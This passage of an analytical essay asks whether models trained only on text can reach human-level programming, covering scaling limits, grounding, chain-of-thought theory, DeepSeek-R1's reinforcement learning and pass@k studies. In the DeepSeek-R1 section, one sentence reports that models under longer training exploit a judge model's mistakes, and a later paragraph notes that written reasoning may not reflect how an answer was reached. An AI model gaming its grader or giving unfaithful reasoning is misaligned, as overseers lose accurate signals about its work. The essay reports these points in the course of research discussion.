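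A museum's founding year could be any of about 500 years, so it takes about 9 bits to specify. A billion unrelated facts of this kind would need 9 billion bits. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, that is between 2.25 and 4.5 billion parameters. Better training cannot lower this minimum, because the model could not work out the dates from other information.

Li tested models on 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Among 93 models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, but a model's size inferred from its score can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size.

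Other abilities have improved without extra parameters. Han, Liu and Sun (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared open models released since 2023 on five widely used tests. They estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every 3.3 months, though they caution that the rate depends on the tests and the reference model. At that rate, the number would fall by a factor of about 12 in a year. It cannot fall indefinitely, but nobody has established where it would stop.

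Li's explanation is that a procedure can be compressed in a way that unrelated facts cannot. For instance, the rule for carrying a digit in addition is the same for two-digit and 200-digit numbers, so a system that has learned it does not need to store every sum. Programming requires both arbitrary facts, such as the names of many library functions, and procedures, such as following what a loop does. The storage limit applies to the names, but a model with access to documentation can look them up, as programmers do.

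The size of a brain region gives at most a loose upper limit on how large a system must be to have a skill, not a minimum. People program using a brain of a certain size, so a system with as many equally capable parts, suitably connected, could program too. But we can't infer from this whether next-token prediction would produce the right connections. In 2022, Millidge estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to 10 to 30 trillion parameters. He thought developers could plausibly reach that size within a decade and saw no fundamental obstacle. The quantitative argument therefore doesn't support premise 4, because it implies that a model that is too small only needs to be made larger.

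## What can be learned from text alone

According to Premise 4, training on more text will not produce the functions that human-level programming requires. This could be true because text lacks the necessary information, or because next-token prediction is a poor way to extract it. A larger model cannot learn what the text doesn't contain, but it may learn things that were too rare or difficult for a smaller one.

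### What next-token prediction rewards

Over a large body of text, the expected value of the loss $L$, the average penalty that training reduces, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q).$$

Here $P$ stands for the real probabilities of each continuation and $Q$ for the model's. The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the text would be even with perfect knowledge of how people write. The second term measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities and is zero only if they match. Training can reduce only this term. If a calculation determined what someone wrote, a model that cannot reproduce the calculation's result will usually have a higher loss than one that can.

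Suppose a tutorial shows a loop that adds 3, 5 and 8, followed by the printed output, 16. A model that has learned only that such examples print small numbers might give 16 a probability of 2%, for a penalty of 3.9, while a model that works out the sum might give it 99%, for a penalty of 0.01. Training a model to predict a program's output therefore rewards it for working out the result.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, regardless of how the model computes it. A model might predict a program's output correctly because it memorised a popular tutorial or because the preceding sentence reveals the answer. These shortcuts fail on an unfamiliar program with no hints. Next-token prediction also rewards modelling the people who write about programs, as well as the programs themselves, because when a beginner posts a mistaken answer on a forum,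 the best prediction is that mistake.

### A small reward for a rare computation

This pressure can be very weak. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a certain computation, and that learning it raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by

$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 0.0002$$

nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A dull improvement to common words can be worth more. Raising the probability of one token in 100 from 50% to 60% lowers the loss by about 0.0018 nats, eight times as much.

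The average loss is therefore a poor guide to skill. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay, notes that even the small GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet it did far worse than people on most tests. The essay suggests that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter. In a line that reports a program's output, the number matters more than the words around it, but the loss counts every token equally.

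Scaling lowers the average loss in a regular way. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, fitted the lowest text loss their models reached with an amount of computation $C$ to the curve

$$L(C) = E + \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\beta}.$$

$E$ is the level that the curve approaches, $C_c$ sets its scale and $\beta$ sets how fast it falls. If the loss can still fall by 0.5 nats, the rare computation accounts for only 0.04% of that. If it can fall by only 0.01 nats, the computation accounts for 2%. This suggests that a model would learn rare computations late, after most of the more common patterns. The Pythia models' scores are consistent with this, since their grammar scores levelled off early in training while their reasoning scores kept rising. But the curve doesn't show when a particular skill will appear, and learning it might take more computing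 power than anyone can afford to buy.

The example probably understates how strongly training pushes a model to learn a skill as general as tracking a changing value. That skill also helps to predict recipes, football reports and bank statements, so it affects many more tokens than those in printed output. Even if only one token in 10,000 were an example, the 14 trillion tokens on which ZAYA1-8B trained would contain 1.4 billion examples.

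Developers can also choose training documents in which one token in 100 depends on the computation. Learning the computation then lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats, a hundred times as much as before. A model's failure to learn something from ordinary web pages is therefore weak evidence that it cannot be learned from text.

### What text records of a programmer's skill

A code repository holds finished code, tests, bug reports and a history of revisions. A revision shows a function before and after a repair, but it seldom shows the repairs the programmer tried first, the files they opened to find the fault, or why they rejected a simpler design. The order of the text can also differ from the order in which it was written. A Python file often begins by importing the libraries it uses, but the programmer may have added one of those lines last, after discovering that the code needed it. A model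 trained on the file has to predict the import before it receives the code that explains it.

Other text fills some of these gaps. On question-and-answer sites, people post code that doesn't work, the error message and what they have tried. Bug reports often contain arguments about causes, and tutorials explain decisions that an experienced programmer would make without comment. But the people who write these leave out what their readers already know.

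Text teaches much less of the skill of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left steers left, which brings the wheels back under the body. A book can state this rule, but the rider also has to sense how fast the bicycle is tipping and turn the handlebars by the right amount at the right moment. Few people could write down those amounts, and a reader who memorised them would still have to learn to feel the tipping.

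Most of what a code repository omits about a programmer's work could be recorded as text. The programmer's commands, error messages and deleted drafts are already text, and model developers can record them or generate more by letting a model run code. The programmer's unwritten thoughts are harder to obtain, but worked explanations can substitute for some of them.

### Finished code and worked solutions

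Training on code might improve a model's reasoning in general if it teaches the model to follow exact steps. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several earlier findings that training on code improved reasoning even on tasks unrelated to programming. Researchers had attributed this to code being logically consistent, built from smaller parts and unambiguous.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by training models from scratch on a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They separated finished, runnable code, stripped of comments and explanations, from documents that mix code with prose. They then trained models with and without the finished code, keeping the mixed documents in both cases. When they removed the code, they added more of everything else to keep the total amount of text the same.

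Training on finished code greatly improved programming, as expected, but lowered scores on difficult mathematics. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the share of mathematics the same but replaced some of it with solutions more explicitly structured into subgoals, separate cases and checks. The table shows how each change affected the scores.

| Mathematics test | Including finished code | Using more structured solutions |
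|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CMath | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| College Math | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |
| Average reported for mathematics | −14.4% | +17.6% |

The structured solutions barely changed programming scores, which fell by about 1%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains probably came from documents that combine code, prose and mathematics. One earlier study had counted web-page markup as code, although such files contain a lot of ordinary text.

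Every token of code replaced a token of other text, including mathematics, so the experiment measures which text is the better use of a fixed number of training tokens. The losses in the middle column therefore don't show that code damages mathematical ability. For the right-hand column, the researchers selected structured solutions with a classifier trained to tell code from other text, and the solutions it picked were over five times as long as those in a standard collection. Their length or quality may have helped as much as their visible steps.

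Including mathematical text also raised scores by 37% on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but lowered them by 17% on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short functions do with given inputs. This may be because mathematical text helps a model devise algorithms but takes the place of text that would help it trace them.

These trade-offs may change as models grow. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in simpler models with 1 and 5 billion parameters. But *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material and found weaker trade-offs at the larger of two model sizes, both tiny by current standards. With 240 million parameters, a mixture that raised scores on one test often lowered them on similar tests. With 1 billion, scores on similar tests tended to rise together.

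### Why text might not be enough

A stronger version of premise 4 is that no choice of text would be enough. It goes back to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find every word defined by other unknown words, and would need some link to the world to get started. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trace the debate from Harnad to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

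Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the valid Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. Nothing in its training would connect the code with what the code does.

Real training text does contain such connections. Tutorials print results, and a test file may say that doubling 4 should give 8. According to Xie and Alanwar, William Merrill and colleagues later showed that a learner could use statements like these to imitate understanding in languages whose expressions behave transparently enough. If an expression can have different values in different contexts, as x + 1 does in most programming languages, the task can become impossible to compute. But this is the worst case, and programmers can't predict what every possible program will do either.

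The grounding objection is also weaker for code than for ordinary words. The word "flower" refers to something outside the text that people see and smell, whereas the variable in x + 1 refers to a value in the computer, which text can state completely. The objection is stronger when a program has to deal with the world outside the computer, as when a customer complains that a button is too hard to reach.

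Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models receive as text. The figures are plausible. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child who has been awake for 16,000 hours by age four would therefore have received about 70 trillion bytes. At four bytes each, the 14 trillion tokens used to train ZAYA1-8B come to about 56 trillion bytes.

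*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that the raw rate of sensory data means little, because most of what people see is repetitive. The essay adds that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be surprising if the quantity of sensory data were crucial. Some programmers are blind, which would be surprising for the same reason.

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence begins before language, with the ability to model a changing world, predict the effects of actions and choose among them. Mice do this without text and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Children do it before they can talk, and he thinks this is partly why they learn language so quickly. Developers who scale language models instead start with a simple method for learning patterns and hope that world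 models and reasoning emerge.

He thinks this explains why models' abilities are so uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored as well as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play noughts and crosses. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but scored less than 75% on a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds.

These failures show that a model can have an advanced skill without the simpler ones that people learn first. They are poor evidence that text lacks the information needed for the simpler skills, since a complete strategy for noughts and crosses fits on a page. Tenenbaum himself calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing" for those with a trillion dollars. He instead proposes having a language model translate sentences into probabilistic programs, which represent uncertain knowledge about the world, and having separate software reason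 with them. He also expects AI coding tools to cut the time it takes to write such programs from weeks to a day or less. He is arguing about the best route to human-like intelligence, and his proposal relies on language models being able to write code.

### How much of the world's structure text carries

The best-known evidence on the other side is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022 and trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It received no rules and no picture of the board, yet its predictions were nearly always legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a small program that extracts a particular fact from a model's activations, and the probe identified which squares held black or white discs. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the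 new position. The model was therefore using a representation of the board that it had learned from lists of moves alone.

Othello is an unusually favourable case. The legal moves depend on the board at every turn, so tracking the board helps predict nearly every token. Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce a model of the situation behind a text, but not that it will do so when most of the text can be predicted without one.

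Training on ordinary text also leaves traces of this kind. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from the activations of Llama 2 models. Such a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could read spatial information from one pathway of two models, but removing that information did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

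In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world. They compared which items each model treats as similar. A text model and an image model agree if, for example, the first places "orange" near "lemon" and the second places photographs of the two fruits near each other. Larger and better models agreed more, but their score reached only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

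In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) argues that text should be especially informative because language leaves out most details and keeps those that people care about. Thirty seconds of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as *War and Peace*. With fewer details, text has fewer possible continuations, which makes prediction manageable. Rothschild points out that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects have trained extensively on natural language. He concludes that language is a useful medium for thought as well as for communication.

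His comparison doesn't control for the enormous amounts of money and data that language models have also received. He also grants that the models of 2024 were weak at the precise reasoning needed for logic and mathematics. Compression may explain both results. A sentence like "she fixed the bug" is easy to reason about because it omits the details, but a programmer needs them.

### Which human concepts models recover from text

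Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry in a codebook that speakers share. Text shows how the entries relate, but each person fills in their meaning through the senses. On this view, a text-trained model should do well on aspects of meaning that depend on relations between words and worse on those that depend on perception.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found roughly this pattern for about 4,400 words. They gave four models the instructions that people had received in two large rating studies. Seven of the ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not about a particular sense or movement. Six were about how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, including touch, smell and sensations inside the body. Five were about actions with a given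 part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

The researchers then compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with one another. The table counts the ratings on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Training data | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
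| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models trained only on text did not reach this standard for any sense or any kind of movement. Xu and colleagues suggest either that people seldom describe the movements involved in an activity or that knowledge of these movements depends more on having a body. More detailed text might help if the first explanation is right, but the second implies a limit on what models can learn from text.

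GPT-4 did much better, but this alone is weak evidence that training on images helped, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and Gemini was also trained on images. Better evidence is that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people associate most closely with sight. The strength of this association accounted for about 70% of the variation in the gains, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

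Text may contain some sensory information that is hard to extract. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a finding that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improves a model's other ratings. The ratings are also text, so the model did not need direct sensory or motor experience to improve.

Newer models do better when a question names the feature. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns for features such as colour, taste, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. When the models instead had to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", they gave more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. The best correlation with people was 0.37,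 against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better.

The models therefore supplied some knowledge only when asked for it. The equivalent in programming would be a model that can explain a security flaw when asked but doesn't check for it when writing code. Many of the 21 models had also trained on images, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of text. Rating how strongly people associate "flower" with smell is also very different from any practical skill, especially one that involves working with text.

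### Whether images improve skills tested in text

A more direct way to find out what text lacks is to give a model sensory input as well and then test it on text. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if this model and a text-only model perform the same on a task, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters for that task.

Three studies from 2026 found that adding images to training made little overall difference to performance on text. Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without up to 75 billion more tokens from images and their accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests, including programming and mathematics, were about the same. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in whether the images had any content. Text loss and the average score on 15 text tests improved with scale in almost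 the same way in both, although the models that received real images did better on coding, general understanding and common sense. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that visual data had minimal effect on language performance, while text improved image generation.

Wu and colleagues estimated that a model trained with three image-related tokens for every ten text tokens needs about 17% more computation than one trained only on text to reach the same text loss.

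Spatial reasoning is the main exception. Wu and colleagues found that training with images improved performance on spatial puzzles written entirely in words. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. In each one, they found the direction $v$ that separates the model's average activations for text from those for images, scaled to length 1. While the model worked on a text problem, they removed some or all of this component from its activations $h$:

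$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h^{\top}v)\,v.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component completely. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task of following instructions such as "take three steps and turn left", and raised accuracy at evaluating logical expressions by 5.6 points. None of the 101 random directions the researchers tried had a comparable effect. The model was therefore using something related to vision to solve a spatial problem stated in words, but not a logical one.

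Some models had already learned this component from text. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text-only Qwen comparison models, performance fell 18.5 to about 34 points more on spatial tasks than on symbolic ones. Image training strengthened the component in these models. In Chameleon it seemed to be new, since removing the same direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B lowered accuracy by only 2 points. But that control is weak if the two models were trained separately, because a direction that represents something in one model may not represent anything in another.

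## Written-out reasoning and training on checkable answers

A model may get a program's output wrong if it has to answer at once, even when text contains everything it needs to know about the program. Since GPT-3, developers have had models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and have trained them with rewards for correct answers that a computer can check. These changes matter for premise 4 because they can improve a model's reasoning without making it larger or giving it more human writing.

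### Following a loop

Suppose a program sets x to 1 and then runs a loop five times. On each pass, it replaces x with 2x + i, where i counts up from 1 to 5.

| i | x before | Calculation | x after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 + 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 × 8 + 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 19 | 2 × 19 + 4 | 42 |
| 5 | 42 | 2 × 42 + 5 | 89 |

To follow the loop, a person or a machine has to store the rule, the current value of i and the current value of x. The rule stays the same, but the other two change on every pass, and a mistake carries forward. Someone who gets 18 instead of 19 on the third pass will end up with 85.

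A person with a pencil can write down each value and then needs only the last line to work out the next. A language model can likewise use its own text in place of an internal memory. Once it has written "i = 3, x = 19", those tokens are part of its input, and computing the next line takes one doubling and one addition.

A model that has to answer at once must produce 89 directly from the program, so all the work has to happen inside the network. It might use a shortcut, since x equals $3 \times 2^n - n - 2$ after $n$ passes, which gives 89 for $n = 5$. But this formula exists only because the loop is regular. If the program also halved x whenever x was divisible by 3, each value would depend on the one before in a way that no simple formula captures.

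### What written steps add

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer combines information from the tokens so far and passes its results to the next layer. A longer input gives each layer more to process but does not add layers, so the number of calculations that can build on one another in a single pass stays the same. The model can extend this sequence of calculations by writing tokens, because each token is fed back into the first layer and the next pass can build on it.

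*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much written-out reasoning adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, $n$.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Also any problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
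| Any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, as a program does when it tracks whether it is inside a quotation. The last two rows follow from a more general result,

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)).$$

If a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve a problem in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can solve it in $t(n)$ written steps. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues also showed that a chain of thought lets a transformer of fixed depth solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

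The proofs of what transformers cannot do rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The proofs of what they can do assume small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information across tokens. These latter proofs show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

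### What happens when the written steps disappear

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested how much models depend on what they write. Their main task is related to the loop but harder. It uses 60 rotations that combine like those that leave a twelve-sided die looking the same. The model receives a list of rotations and has to name their combined effect, which depends on their order. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time. He and colleagues argue that on long lists no circuit of fixed depth can do better than guessing.

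Small transformers that learned to write down the running result after each rotation got every answer right, even on lists of 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the running results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. The extra tokens therefore helped only when they contained those results.

The researchers also trained models to answer without writing out a chain of reasoning. Models with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Adding layers lets a model follow a longer list in one pass, but however many layers it has, some lists will be too long.

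Larger models did much worse than the theory allows. Given the same task in words, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight when it could write out a chain of reasoning, but no more than 3% without one. A single pass should be enough for four rotations, since even the two-layer models could follow eight. Without a chain, the larger models also failed on easier versions of the task, which a fixed-depth circuit can solve at any length. Their failure on short lists therefore probably reflects what they had learned rather than a limit on what transformers can compute. Writing out steps also does not guarantee that a model will get them right, since no model scored more than 7.5% beyond eight rotations, even with its full chain.

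The effect was also large in ordinary mathematics. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler, four models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school contest. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed scores by at most 4.5 points, probably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered scores as much as erasing the chain.

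These experiments support a narrow version of the objection to language models. A language model does long calculations poorly in a single pass, and a larger model of the same kind still has a limit. But the objection does not apply to a model that can write out its steps, which are themselves text.

### Byrnes's argument about search

In 2020, before chains of thought were common, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a related argument based on how the brain works in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*. He proposed that the cortex understands things by searching through generative models, which predict what a person would observe if a given hypothesis were true. The search can continue until something fits, as when a programmer stares at a line with a syntax error for several seconds before seeing the problem.

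Byrnes thought that a transformer might learn to imitate this search, but that its fixed number of layers would limit how long the search could run. A transformer that imitated only the first 100 milliseconds of the cortex's processing, for example, could not continue the search beyond that point. He also doubted that a model could learn a new concept permanently from one good explanation, as a student can.

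Byrnes had "very low confidence" in all this, and in a notice added in 2023 he told readers not to assume he still agreed with it. Chains of thought have since weakened his point about time, because a model can continue a search by writing more. But they don't address his point about learning, because writing changes the text the model is working from, not its parameters. A concept the model works out in one conversation is lost in the next unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it.

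### Training on checkable answers

Writing out steps helps a model little if the steps are wrong, and published solutions, like finished code, often leave out the false starts. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead lets the model try many solutions and makes the successful ones more likely.

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, describe how they began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had trained on text by next-token prediction. The same team's longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details of the training. Each round has five steps:

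1. The software picks 32 questions whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
3. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its answer matches the answer key or, for code, if it passes a set of tests. Otherwise the reward is 0. (There is also a reward for using the right format.)
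4. The software compares each reward with the average for the same question.
5. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

The comparison in step 4 gives attempt $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. If four of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody marks the individual steps. If attempts that write down the value of x after each pass succeed more often than those that guess, training makes that habit more common.

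The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went through 10,400 of these rounds without first imitating worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's score. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

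R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the team first trained the base model on thousands of more readable examples, then applied more reinforcement learning. After training on the examples alone, the model scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. Further training raised the score to 79.8%. The team reports strong results on programming contest problems but no large improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering, where tests took too long to run for large-scale reinforcement learning.

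The method also depends on a reliable checker. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. For tasks such as writing, another model has to judge the answers, and with longer training, the model being trained tends to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Whether this is still learning from text

DeepSeek-R1 is still a text-trained model, since everything it receives and produces is text. But some of the information in its training comes from outside any existing text. A mathematician may have written the answer key for a problem, but no one had written down whether each of the model's attempts was right. For code, that information comes from running the program.

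In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and training adjusts the model based on the result. This provides the link between code and its effects that was missing from Bender and Koller's thought experiment.

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so the verdicts on R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million attempts total less than 0.7 megabytes, about as much as a novel in plain text. DeepSeek-V3 Base, the model R1-Zero started from, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This suggests that most of what R1-Zero knew came from text, but it doesn't show where its skill came from, because a few bits can be enough to pick out a useful procedure.

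A defender of premise 4 could reply that reinforcement learning is a different method, so its success doesn't show that more text would have been enough. It's fair to take "scaling" to mean keeping the method much the same. But that limits the argument to models trained only on next-token prediction, and few leading models are now trained that way. The Atlantic and The Verge used the argument to doubt a whole industry's approach, and this narrower version can't support such a broad conclusion.

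### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. To find out, they compare models with and without the training by success within k attempts, written pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of its k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

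$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. The average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 2% to 45%. But if the model gets 256 attempts at each problem and needs only one to be correct, the average falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

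Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

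Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right and found a valid chain of thought for 24 of them. For code, passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. They found that the base models already gave reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the training had made good solutions easier to find without creating new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

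Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation and a remedy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every score $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Ordinary training therefore teaches the model least about the problems it is least able to solve.

To remedy this, they found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, success within 256 attempts on three mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, so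 the result fits Yue's finding about distillation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning can create abilities by itself. Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic studies, including one in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what models could solve.

On long tasks, there is little difference between creating an ability and making it reliable. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task in about one attempt in a million. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the task in about 82% of attempts. The model had the skills for every step before training, but nobody would have said it could do the task. Professional programming consists mostly of such long tasks.

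Premise 4 has a problem whichever side is right. If Yue and colleagues are right, next-token prediction had already produced, though unreliably, the reasoning that the trained models use. If their critics are right, text-trained models can gain new reasoning abilities by trial and error. However, people did not write all of the training text. The DeepSeek team found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3 Base, and the base model may have learned some of its reasoning from them.

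### Thinking time in people and models

Models that reason in writing produce more tokens on some problems than on others, much as people take longer on some. Andrea de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues compared models' token counts with people's response times in 2025. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that, in their seven reasoning tasks, the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains tracked people's response times, both between easier and harder problems within a task and between tasks. Five other models gave similar results.

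A model might have learned that problems of a certain form usually come with long solutions. To reduce this possibility, Arthur used abductive reasoning, choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the problem's form doesn't show how hard the problem is.

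Arthur gave 160 such problems to eight models and 120 people, each of whom did 40. Longer problems take longer to read, so he removed the effect of length before comparing people's response times with the models' token counts. The two still correlated for all eight models, from 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the only one he classed as a non-reasoning model, to 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33, but its lead over V3 was not statistically reliable. The best model accounted for about 35% of the variation in response times that could be explained given the noise in the data.

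The models also tended to fail on the problems that people found hard. People got 82.5% right on the problems that R1 solved and 47.8% on those it missed. Arthur takes these shared errors as evidence against memorisation. But they may partly reflect the problems themselves. On the problems R1 missed, people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, which could mean that both explanations were plausible.

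Similar effort does not show that people and models reason in the same way, because the demands of the task alone can produce the correlation. For example, a person sorting cards by hand and a computer sorting a list both take longer with more items, even if they use different methods. Critics of de Varda and colleagues make this objection, and Arthur agrees that reporting the correlation is not a claim about mechanism. Another critic questions whether the length of a model's written reasoning measures effort at all, since a model may write words that play no part in reaching its answer.

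Researchers could get better evidence by interfering with one step of the reasoning and checking whether people and models then make the same mistakes. Interventions so far suggest that people and models differ. Kean's patients could still find rules after losing most of their grammar, but the models that He and colleagues tested lost most of their mathematical accuracy without written reasoning.

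## How well text-trained models program

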